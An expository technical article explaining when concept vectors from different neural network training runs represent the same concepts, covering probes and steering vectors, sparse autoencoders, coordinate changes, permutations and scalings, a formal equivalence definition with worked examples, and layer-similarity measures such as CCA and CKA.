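# When two sets of learned concept vectors are the same: linear maps, permutations, scalings and how to test for a match

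## Concept vectors and why their coordinates are arbitrary

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as the colour red or a happy tone, inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, extract these vectors to detect a concept in the network's processing or to strengthen or weaken it. The numbers depend partly on the concept and partly on chance during training, so it is hard to tell whether two vectors from different training runs represent the same concept. This is mostly a linear algebra problem, and two dimensions are enough to show most of it.

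### Activations and linear concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and a list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The individual numbers (the neurons) often have no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

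Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond instead to directions in the space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to the vector for a male word gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from word embeddings to more recent cases, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the activation along that direction, the model tended to write about the bridge.

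The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, has known counterexamples. For instance, some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which needs a plane rather than a single direction. The weak form, that some features are directions, has considerable support, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to refute. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how one defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black from white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "yours" with 99%. A claim that a concept is linear therefore needs to specify the model, layer, definition and dataset. It makes sense to ask whether two vectors match only where such a claim holds.

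### Reading a concept and writing it

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines an atom as a one-dimensional concept given by a vector a. The atom's evaluation on an input with representation z is the inner product ⟨a, z⟩, the sum a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … over the coordinates. If an atom stands for redness, the images with ⟨a, z⟩ = b are those that contain an object with redness b. The concept "small dark red objects" requires two atoms, one for redness with a high value and one for size with a low value.

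We use the vector *a* to read a value from an activation. To put a concept into an activation, we add a vector, which may differ from *a*. Interpretability researchers usually call the first vector a probe and the second a steering vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes the hypothesis in two ways, connecting one to probing and the other to steering.

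Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Some numbers make it concrete. Let the writing vector for cat be (1, 0) and the one for happy (1, 1). A text with cat at 2 and happy at 1 then has the activation

z = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1).

The reading vectors (1, −1) for cat and (0, 1) for happy recover the values exactly: 3 − 1 = 2, and 1. Reading with cat's writing vector (1, 0) would give 3 instead of 2, because the happy feature adds 1. The readout works because each feature's reading vector is orthogonal to the other's writing vector. The two writing vectors don't have to be orthogonal to each other, and here they aren't. Garg and colleagues prove that recovery can be good even when a feature's own reading and writing vectors are almost orthogonal. If all the vectors have length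 one and recovery is exact, each feature's reading and writing vectors must be the same.

An atom therefore has two vectors, and either may be called the concept vector. Rajendran and colleagues use the term for the reading vector, but in work on dictionaries it usually means the writing vector.

### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A language model presumably deals with far more concepts than any of its layers has neurons. A dictionary is a set of atoms whose weighted sums reconstruct the activations, and it is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the space has dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct the same activation in more than one way. For example, if the writing vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could be one unit of the third, one unit each of the first two, or a mixture of the two. Sparsity, the requirement that only a few atoms be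 active on any input, favours the first option because it uses only one atom.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary from a large sample of activations. Its encoder computes a value for each atom i,

fᵢ(z) = ReLU(⟨eᵢ, z − b⟩ + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is the encoder vector, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The list of all these values is the code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as b + Σ fᵢ(z)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the decoder vector. So the encoder vector reads and the decoder vector writes; the evaluation ⟨eᵢ, z⟩ enters the code only after the offsets and the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the code, which pushes most values to zero.

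Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. Given the neuron described above, an atom that responds only to Korean text would be a success for the method.

### A change of coordinates that changes nothing

Suppose the next step of a network uses the activation z only through a matrix product Wz. If we replace z by Tz, where T is any invertible matrix, and W by WT⁻¹, the product doesn't change. The network therefore computes the same function, although its activations are different.

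A reading vector has to change along with the activations if it is to return the same value, and the right change is not T itself. It is T^(−T), the transpose of the inverse:

⟨T^(−T)a, Tz⟩ = aᵀT⁻¹Tz = ⟨a, z⟩.

Rajendran and colleagues make the same observation with the roles of the two matrices swapped. They conclude that no method can remove this ambiguity, because nobody observes the underlying space directly. Writing vectors are parts of an activation, so T transforms them in the same way it transforms activations.

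One possible T sends (x, y) to (x + 2y, x + 3y), and its transposed inverse sends (x, y) to (3x − y, −2x + y). The two maps give the following results for the cat and happy example.

| | Before | After | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation z | (3, 1) | (5, 6) | T |
| Cat, writing vector | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | T |
| Happy, writing vector | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | T |
| Cat, reading vector | (1, −1) | (4, −3) | T^(−T) |
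| Happy, reading vector | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | T^(−T) |
| Value of cat | 2 | 4·5 − 3·6 = 2 | none |
| Value of happy | 1 | −5 + 6 = 1 | none |

Suppose the two columns come from two models and a researcher compares the arrays directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The array (1, 1) is happy's writing vector in the first model and cat's writing vector in the second, so two different concepts have a cosine similarity of 1. Cat's reading vector in the first model, (1, −1), and its writing vector in the second, (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0, although the concept is the same.

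If T is known, applying it to the writing vectors fixes the first of these errors. It does not fix the second, because reading and writing vectors transform by different rules. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace much confusion to software storing both kinds as arrays of the same length. They prove that in two or more dimensions, no conversion from reading to writing vectors is consistent under every invertible T, except the one that sends every vector to zero. Any other conversion depends on a chosen way of measuring angles and lengths, and holds only for those T that preserve it. Within one model, a cosine between a probe and a steering vector can be meaningful if the geometry is stated. Across models with unrelated coordinates, encoder vectors should be compared only with encoder vectors, and decoder vectors only with decoder vectors,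 after accounting for T.

Real networks have this freedom in some places. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one case at a language model's output, where the probability of each next token (a word or part of one) depends on the inner product between a vector for the context and a vector for the token. Multiplying all token vectors by A and all context vectors by A^(−T) leaves every probability unchanged. Yao and colleagues give a second case inside the attention mechanism, where the model compares "query" and "key" vectors by inner product, which the same pair of transformations leaves unchanged. There is much less freedom where a network applies ReLU to each neuron separately, because a T that mixes the neurons would generally change the function.

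Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact even if other weights could have done the same job. They answer that this fact concerns one training run, and that anyone who wants to claim more has to show that the geometry recurs in other runs. It also doesn't make the coordinates of two separately trained networks comparable, since nothing in ordinary training aligns their axes.

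### Order and length

Even when the coordinates are fixed, two further freedoms remain, the first of which is the order of the atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains this with a shuffled SAE, made by putting a trained SAE's encoder vectors in random order and rearranging its decoder vectors to match. Each atom keeps its own encoder and decoder vectors, and the reconstruction is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter. The shuffled SAE therefore computes the same function with the same atoms, though its weight matrices may look nothing like the original ones. An atom's number has no meaning outside its training run. In one of the paper's comparisons, an atom for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", was number 1,817 in the first SAE, and its close counterpart was number 66 in the second.

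The second is length. Two units of (1, 0) and one unit of (2, 0) add the same vector to an activation, so a scale factor can move between the code and the decoder vector. In an SAE with ReLU, multiplying an encoder vector and its offset cᵢ by a positive s and dividing the decoder vector by s leaves the output unchanged but changes the sparsity penalty. If the lengths were free, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and growing the decoder vectors, without making the codes any sparser. The standard recipe therefore holds every decoder vector at length one, which, as Paulo and Belrose note, also removes the freedom of scale.

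Normalising removes the ambiguity of scale only within one coordinate system. Cat's writing vector has length 1 before the change of coordinates above and length √2 after it. If we normalise the vector again in the new coordinates, we have to raise cat's value from 2 to about 2.83 to compensate. So the relative scale of matching atoms in two models is still undetermined, even if both SAEs follow the same convention.

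### Counting as the same

An equivalence relation is a rule for treating different things as the same for some purpose. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 are different expressions for the same number. The rule must meet three conditions: everything is equivalent to itself; if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A; and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Changes of coordinates meet these conditions because leaving the coordinates alone counts as a change, the inverse of a change T is also a change, and so is one change followed by another. Reorderings and non-zero rescalings meet them too.

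A similarity threshold fails the third condition. Suppose three vectors lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and two vectors count as the same if their cosine is above 0.7. The first matches the second (0.77) and the second matches the third (0.77), but the first does not match the third (0.17). Thresholds are useful in measurement, but they cannot define when two concepts are the same.

All the things equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence class. For the cat and happy example under changes of coordinates, the class contains both columns of the table and every further column that another T would produce. An invariant is a quantity that has the same value throughout the class. The values 2 and 1 are invariants here, and so is the inner product of cat's reading vector with its own writing vector, which is 1 in both columns. The cosine between those two vectors is not an invariant,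 since it falls from 0.71 to 0.14. If the relation also allows rescaling, the values 2 and 1 are no longer invariants either. What one may report about a set of concepts therefore depends on the choice of relation. Yao and colleagues describe the trade-off in this choice. A wide relation leaves few invariants, while a narrow one can lead researchers to report accidents of the coordinates as findings.

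Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same network and data, changing only the seed, which sets the random initial weights. The result is two lists of perhaps 32,000 vectors each. Both SAEs read the same activations, so a comparison has no unknown T to account for, only differences in order and length. With SAEs from two different networks, T is unknown as well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat two dictionaries as equivalent if their atoms agree up to order and non-zero scale. Using a similarity threshold, Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of the atoms in common between two large SAEs on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The two runs may have found different concepts, or largely the same ones in a form that the comparison missed.

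## A formal definition of when two concept sets are the same

Each training run gives us a way of turning inputs into vectors and a set of concept vectors for reading them. Rajendran and colleagues state an exact condition for two such descriptions to count as the same. They needed it for a theorem on which concepts one can recover from data, but it makes sense for any two descriptions of the same inputs. The condition consists of two equations, one about the numbers that the concepts assign to inputs and one about the concept vectors. The second equation holds for almost any two sets of vectors, so whether two descriptions match depends almost entirely on the first.

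### Concepts, atoms and valuations

Every input x, for instance an image, has a representation z in a d-dimensional space. A function f maps representations to inputs, so x = f(z). It may be highly nonlinear, but it must be differentiable and must map different representations to different inputs, so that we can recover z = f⁻¹(x). We assume only that the concepts of interest are linear in z, so the coordinates of z don't have to be the real causes of the image.

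Definition 1 defines a concept as a linear map A, in practice a matrix with d columns. A valuation b is a list of one number per row, and an input z satisfies the concept with valuation b if Az = b. An atom is a concept with a single row (Definition 2). The concept "small dark red objects" has two rows, one for redness and one for size. If z has three dimensions, the inputs with a given redness form a plane, and those with a given redness and a given size form a line. Changing b moves the plane or line parallel to itself.

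Definition 3 describes the data. Someone who collects pictures of dark red objects starts from a general collection and keeps the pictures that look dark red, with some errors of judgement. If p(z) is the density of the general collection and q the density of the error, the filtered collection has a density proportional to

p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩),

with one such factor for each row if the concept has several. The theory works with the general collection and one filtered collection per concept.

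### Two descriptions of the same inputs

Suppose a second description represents the same inputs by z′ and has the concept matrix A′. Definition 4 relates it to the first by two equations:

A′z′ = ΛPA(z + w) for every input,

A′ = PAT⁻¹.

Here w is a vector, P is a permutation matrix, Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and T is an invertible matrix. If there are several concepts, each has its own P and Λ, but they all share w and T. In Definition 4, the concepts are identifiable if every description that reproduces all the datasets has this relation to the original one. In this section, we use only the relation, without claiming that the concepts are identifiable.

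Rajendran and colleagues assume that all concepts draw their rows from one set of linearly independent atoms a₁, …, aₙ, which means that no atom is a weighted sum of the others. The first equation then gives a pairing of the atoms. If π(i) is the partner of atom i,

⟨a′_π(i), z′⟩ = λᵢ(⟨aᵢ, z⟩ + ⟨aᵢ, w⟩).

Each symbol stands for a choice unrelated to the concepts. The shift w sets the zero point, which is how Celsius and Kelvin differ. It affects an atom only through ⟨aᵢ, w⟩. P is the order in which we list the atoms. Λ contains the units, and a negative entry reverses a scale, so a high number means little redness instead of much. T is the choice of coordinates for the space that contains the concept vectors.

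Two descriptions are not equivalent if one mixes the atoms of the other. For example, the rows "redness plus size" and "redness minus size" contain the same information as redness and size, but neither is a rescaled version of an original atom. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition. In its model of learning from several related tasks, only the subspace that the concept vectors span matters, so any rotation of the vectors within that subspace gives the same concept. This suits a concept whose individual axes have no meaning of their own, but it would be too loose for a dictionary. A researcher comparing dictionaries wants to know whether the atom for Korean text has a match, and a rotation could spread that atom over many others.

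Other work uses relations closer to Definition 4. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) defines equivalence for a general set of allowed transformations, with relabelling and scaling as two examples. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) is about changes in concepts between inputs, so a constant shift cancels out. Its theory determines these changes up to an invertible linear map or, with a sparsity penalty and further assumptions, up to permutation and rescaling.

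### An example with two atoms in three dimensions

Let redness be a₁ = (1, 1, 0) and size a₂ = (0, 1, 1). An input with z = (2, 1, 3) has redness 2 + 1 = 3 and size 1 + 3 = 4.

The second description lists size first. It moves the zero points by w = (1, 0, −1), which adds 1 to redness and −1 to size. It then doubles size and reverses the sign of redness, so Λ has the diagonal entries 2 and −1. Its concept vectors are simply (1, 0, 0) for size and (0, 1, 0) for redness. For three inputs this gives:

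| z | Redness | Size | z′ | Size in the second description | Redness in the second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 3 | 4 | (6, −4, 30) | 6 | −4 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 3 | (4, −3, 2) | 4 | −3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (−2, −2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

In every row, the new size is 2 · (old size − 1) and the new redness is −(old redness + 1). For the first input, these are 2 · (4 − 1) = 6 and −(3 + 1) = −4.

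The third coordinate of z′ is z₃ + z₃³, which is not linear in z. The definition allows this because both concept vectors in the second description have a zero third entry. Rajendran and colleagues point out that the filtered datasets contain no information about directions outside the span of the concepts, so no method can determine them from this data.

For the second equation, we need a T that connects the vectors, such as the matrix with rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its first two rows are the old vectors for size and redness, and the third can be any row that keeps T invertible. Applied to z = (2, 1, 3), this T gives (4, 3, 3), whereas z′ is (6, −4, 30). So T in Definition 4 only has to connect the concept vectors. It doesn't have to turn one model's activations into the other's, as the change of coordinates did in the cat and happy example.

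### Why this is an equivalence relation

Rajendran and colleagues prove in Lemma 3 that the relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive if the atoms are linearly independent. Reflexivity follows from setting w = 0 and choosing identity matrices for P, Λ and T.

For symmetry, we have to get from the second description back to the first. The pairing, T and the scaling are all easy to invert, but inverting ΛP reverses the order of the two matrices and gives P⁻¹Λ⁻¹. We can rewrite this as (P⁻¹Λ⁻¹P)P⁻¹. The matrix in brackets is diagonal, so the result is again a permutation followed by a scaling, as required.

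The shift is harder. Solving the equation for the old evaluation gives

⟨aᵢ, z⟩ = (1/λᵢ)(⟨a′_π(i), z′⟩ − λᵢ⟨aᵢ, w⟩).

Under the definition, the correction inside the bracket has to come from a single vector w′ that serves all atoms at once. We therefore need a w′ with

⟨a′_π(i), w′⟩ = −λᵢ⟨aᵢ, w⟩ for i = 1, …, n.

These are n linear equations for the coordinates of w′. The proof uses the linear independence of the vectors on the left here, because it guarantees a solution for any numbers on the right. In the example, w′ has to add 2 to the new size and 1 to the new redness, so w′ = (2, 1, 0) works. The first input's size then returns to (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and its redness to −(−4 + 1) = 3.

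The paper says only that transitivity is similar. Written out, suppose a third description follows from the second with a shift v and scalings μ. Atom i of the first description then reaches the third with the scaling μ_π(i)λᵢ. The combined shift u has to satisfy

⟨aᵢ, u⟩ = ⟨aᵢ, w⟩ + ⟨a′_π(i), v⟩/λᵢ for every i.

These are again n equations with arbitrary numbers on the right, and they have a solution because the aᵢ are linearly independent. We combine the pairings by applying one after the other, and we combine the two matrices T in the same way.

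In Remark 3, Rajendran and colleagues state that the lemma is false without the assumption on the atoms, and that one would then have to place the scaling differently. They give no example, but a small one shows how symmetry can fail. Let both descriptions have the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third being the sum of the other two. Suppose that all inputs lie on a line, with z = (t, t + 1) in the first description and z′ = (t + 1, 3t + 3) in the second, where t varies from input to input. The evaluations are

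t, t + 1, 2t + 1 in the first, and t + 1, 3t + 3, 4t + 4 in the second.

We get the second list from the first with w = (1, 0) and the scalings 1, 3 and 2. To go back, we would have to add −1, 0 and −2 to the three evaluations before rescaling them. But any vector w′ adds to the third evaluation the sum of what it adds to the first two, which here is −1 instead of the required −2. Pairing the atoms in another order doesn't help. So the second description is equivalent to the first, but not the other way round.

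The relation fails in this example partly because the inputs lie on a line. If they filled the plane, the dependence among the atoms would force all three scalings to be equal, and a suitable w′ would exist. So dependent atoms can break the relation, but whether they do also depends on the data.

### A wrong sign in the valuation formula

Definition 4 also contains a formula for the valuation in the second description, and its sign is wrong. The correct one follows from the first equation. If an input satisfies Az = b, then

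b′ = A′z′ = ΛP(Az + Aw) = ΛP(b + Aw).

The preprint by Rajendran and colleagues has b′ = ΛP(b − Aw) instead. For the first input in the table, b = (3, 4) and Aw = (1, −1). The plus sign gives (6, −4), which matches the table, while the minus sign gives (10, −2). Replacing w by −w everywhere doesn't fix the formula, because the same w also appears in the equation for the evaluations.

The appendix confirms the plus sign. For one atom, and with Gaussian errors of width σ, the two descriptions fit the same filtered dataset only if

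(⟨a, z⟩ − b)²/2σ² and (λ(⟨a, z⟩ + ⟨a, w⟩) − b′)²/2σ′²

differ by a constant. Both are parabolas in ⟨a, z⟩, so their lowest points must coincide, which gives b′ = λ(b + ⟨a, w⟩). Their curvatures must also agree, so σ′ = |λ|σ: whoever changes the unit of a concept has to change the unit of the error too. The preprint solves these equations with a minus sign in one line and then states the general result with a plus sign in the next. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, have the same mismatch between the definition and the end of the proof.

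Definition 4 appears to contain a slip that doesn't affect the main theorem. The proof correctly subtracts the same offset from evaluations and valuations when it puts descriptions into a standard form. But anyone who implements Definition 4 as printed will look for the concept at the wrong values.

### Comparing the vectors alone tests nothing

For any two sets of n linearly independent vectors in spaces of the same dimension, there is an invertible linear map T that takes one set exactly to the other. Finding such a T between n concept vectors from each of two models therefore does not show that the models share these concepts.

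The proof is short. Let a₁, …, aₙ and a′₁, …, a′ₙ be the two sets, in any order. Add d − n further vectors to each so that both become bases of the d-dimensional space. There is exactly one linear map S that sends every vector of the second basis to its partner in the first, and S is invertible because it takes a basis to a basis. Let T be the transpose of S. Then aᵢ = Tᵀa′ᵢ for every i, which is the same as

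a′ᵢᵀ = aᵢᵀT⁻¹,

the second equation of Definition 4 for atom i.

This argument doesn't depend on what the vectors mean, so it also works if we pair redness with size, or if the second set consists of random vectors, which are almost surely independent as long as n is at most d. Ten atoms can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and a perfect T exists for each. In their proof, Rajendran and colleagues first establish the pairing from the data and then obtain T from linear independence alone. The equation for the vectors therefore adds no requirement to the definition when the atoms are independent.

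The argument assumes that we may choose T to fit the concept vectors. If T is determined in some other way, the vectors can fail to match, so comparing them is informative. For two SAEs on the same layer of one network, the activations are identical (z′ = z). If two of their encoder vectors give the same evaluations up to scale and shift, on activations that don't all lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, one vector is a multiple of the other. For two different networks, a researcher could estimate a map from their activations on shared inputs and only then apply it to the concept vectors. That comparison is also informative, but the information comes from the shared inputs.

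### What the evaluations can test

The first equation is much harder to satisfy. For each pair of atoms, the evaluations of one plotted against those of the other, over all shared inputs, must lie on a straight line that is neither horizontal nor vertical. We can choose the slope λᵢ freely, and if the atoms are independent we can also choose each line's offset separately, because a suitable w exists for any list of offsets. Such a line always fits two inputs with different evaluations, so it takes at least a third input to contradict the pairing.

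The table above has just enough inputs to show this. Old redness takes the values 3, 2 and 1, and new redness takes the values −4, −3 and −2, so the pairs lie on a line with slope −1. New size takes the values 6, 4 and −2. If we pair old redness with new size instead, the slope is 2 between the first two inputs and 6 between the last two, so this pairing fails even though a T exists for the vectors.

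With real models, the points will only be close to a line. The correlation coefficient measures how close, and shifts and non-zero rescalings don't change its absolute value, so it is a natural score for this relation. The inputs must also make it possible to tell the concepts apart. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees only objects that are either both red and large or neither, and so cannot separate the two concepts. On such a sample, redness in one model might correlate well with size in another.

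They also compared two CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions. One used a vision transformer and the other a residual network. The researchers embedded computer-generated pictures of simple shapes with both models, used logistic regression to learn an atom for each known property, such as shape, and evaluated the atoms on held-out pictures. The evaluations in the two models were approximately linearly related, as the definition requires. This is modest evidence that the models share these concepts, because the regressions used the same labels in both models, so some agreement was expected. But it does show that the relation can hold approximately between networks with different architectures.

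### The trouble with large dictionaries

Lemma 3 and the theorem that builds on it require linearly independent vectors, so they usually don't cover the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. A linearly independent set in d dimensions can contain at most d vectors, and these dictionaries usually have more. Of the 4,096 atoms that Bricken and colleagues studied in 512 dimensions, at least 3,584 are weighted sums of the others.

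The objection is right, and the difficulty goes beyond the proof. Suppose we double the length of the first atom in the set (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1). Most people would say that the concepts are still the same, and they are under the relation that Song and colleagues use for dictionaries, but not under Definition 4. Any linear map that sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and leaves (0, 1) alone sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), so no T maps the first set to the second, even if we reorder the atoms. T can rescale each atom separately when the atoms are linearly independent, but when one atom is a weighted sum of others, its image must be the same weighted sum of their images.

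Because of the same rigidity, the argument about empty comparisons no longer applies. Once T has matched d independent atoms, it is fully determined and may not map the remaining atoms to their partners. For an overcomplete dictionary, a linear map that matches all the vectors would therefore be a real finding, provided that the relation also allows each atom its own scale.

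## The kinds of transformation and what each one preserves

Definition 4 lets us reorder and rescale atoms but not mix them. Other work on comparing networks allows fewer transformations or far more, so two sets of concepts can count as the same in one paper and different in another. Seven kinds of transformation cover most of the choices.

### From reordering to affine maps

Suppose we describe every input by a list of k numbers, such as the values of k atoms or the activations of k neurons. A transformation turns each list into another list of k numbers. Unlike in the cat and happy example, this changes the values themselves.

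*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines two representations as equivalent if an allowed transformation turns one into the other. The allowed transformations form a group (inverses and combinations of members are also members), so this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, as an equivalence relation must be. The table gives an example of each kind of transformation for redness r and size s.

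| Transformation | (r, s) becomes | Single atoms | Angles | Lengths | Sparsity | Span | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (r, s) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Permutation | (s, r) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Permutation, positive scaling | (2s, 3r) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Permutation, signed scaling | (−2s, 3r) | up to sign | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
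| Rotation and reflection | ((r + s)/√2, (s − r)/√2) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Any invertible linear map | (r, r + s) | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Any affine map | (r + 1, r + s) | no | no | no | no | up to a constant | yes, with an offset |

"Yes" means every transformation of that kind preserves the property. We measure angles and lengths by treating each list as a point in k-dimensional space. Sparsity is the number of non-zero values. The span is the set of all weighted sums of the values, and a linear probe computes one such sum. The last column assumes we can choose the probe's weights freely. If training penalises large weights, a rotation still makes no difference, but an unequal scaling does, because a concept with small values needs large weights.

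Most rows include the ones above them, but neither scaling nor rotation includes the other. Doubling s is not a rotation, and a 45-degree rotation is not a reordering with new scales. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a relation that allows both must allow every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition writes any such map as a rotation or reflection, a scaling of each axis, and another rotation or reflection. For example, the map to (r, r + s) stretches one direction by a factor of 1.62 and shrinks the perpendicular one to 0.62 of its length, with rotations before and after. Many measures therefore combine rotations only with uniform scaling, which multiplies all values by the same factor and so preserves angles.

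### Three hard cases

The linear map in the table is a shear. It leaves the redness atom at (1, 0) and moves the size atom from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The two sets are linearly equivalent, and a probe can still recover size by subtracting the first atom's value from the second's. But the second atom now responds to redness as much as to size. The cosines between old and new atoms are 1 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.85. Rotating both atoms by about 31 degrees changes both of their directions but gives the same mean, so the mean alone can't show whether the sets are related by a shear or a rotation.

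SAEs can also recover concepts up to a linear map without having an atom that matches each one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and ran SAEs on the activations of two language models. Simple classifiers could recover all the concepts from the codes, which suggests that the SAEs had found them up to a linear map. But the SAEs had not found them up to sign and order, because the typical concept was spread over many atoms, and a probe generally needed about ten to reach its best accuracy. Researchers usually steer with the one atom that correlates best with a concept. Linear equivalence doesn't guarantee that this atom is free of other concepts, and in the experiments, steering with a single atom often changed several concepts.

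The second hard case is the sign. Signed scaling treats an atom and its negative as the same, which is reasonable for a scale such as redness. But in an SAE with ReLU, codes can't be negative, and the encoder vectors e and −e belong to different features. With zero offsets, these two features are never active on the same input. If an activation z has ⟨e, z⟩ = 3, their values are 3 and 0, and if ⟨e, z⟩ = −3, they are 0 and 3. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. If we compare two dictionaries by absolute cosine, we may match an atom with the opposite of its real counterpart.

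Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem with an activation function called AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero together with their signs. One atom can then cover both directions, so its sign is arbitrary. Their definition of agreement between two runs allows reordering and sign changes, but it applies the same changes to the codes and the decoder vectors. With non-negative codes, this rules out matches between atoms that point in opposite directions, because a large positive value can't be close to the negative of another positive value. Another reason to check the codes is that, as Nelson and colleagues prove, for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well from identical atoms and still activate different atoms on some of the inputs.

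The third case, a 45-degree rotation, turns the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). All distances and angles between inputs stay the same, but the new atoms are equal mixtures of redness and size, like those that Definition 4 rules out. An input that contains only redness now has two non-zero values. The mean matched cosine is 0.71, lower than for the shear, even though only the shear distorts the geometry. The effect is much stronger in higher dimensions. Some rotations of a 512-dimensional space spread every atom evenly over all 512 axes, so no cosine is above about 0.04.

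*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a visual example from AlexNet, an image classifier whose first layer has 64 filters, many of which detect edges. After a random rotation of the 64 axes, the individual filters showed almost no trace of edge detection, though the layer as a whole contained the same information.

In some networks, we can rotate the activations without changing the output. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) describes language models that use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations don't change the root mean square, so the neighbouring weights can absorb any rotation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so the weights can absorb only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. A statistic that changes under such a rotation can't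 be a property of the function the network computes.

Karasan shows that parallel analysis, a common statistical method for choosing how many principal components to keep, fails this test. It keeps the components whose variances exceed those found after shuffling each coordinate separately. Suppose all the variance lies along one axis and equals 2. Shuffling leaves it at 2, so the method drops the component. After a 45-degree rotation, each axis has a variance of 1 and shuffling leaves about 1 in every direction, so the method now keeps the component. In one of Karasan's experiments, a change of coordinates altered the number of selected components for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the components' variances stayed the same.

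### Similarity measures and the transformations they ignore

Most measures of similarity between networks compare whole layers. They take two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. We first subtract the mean from every column, so adding a constant to a column doesn't change the result.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and one of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. An invertible linear map only changes the weights, and adding a constant doesn't affect correlation, so invertible affine maps don't change the score. This is a problem when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because some invertible linear map then turns almost any X into any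 Y. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure unchanged by all these maps can distinguish X from Y in this case. The second equation of Definition 4 was empty for the same reason, with concept vectors in place of inputs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the inputs with each other first. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first network, YYᵀ does the same for the second, and linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables of numbers. We can compute it without building the tables:

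CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotations and reflections leave inner products unchanged and a uniform scale factor cancels, so CKA ignores exactly these. It ranges from 0 to 1.

The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖_F = √(‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*).

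Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values, the stretch factors in the singular value decomposition. The second form also works if the networks have different numbers of neurons. To ignore uniform scaling as well, we first divide each of X and Y by its norm.

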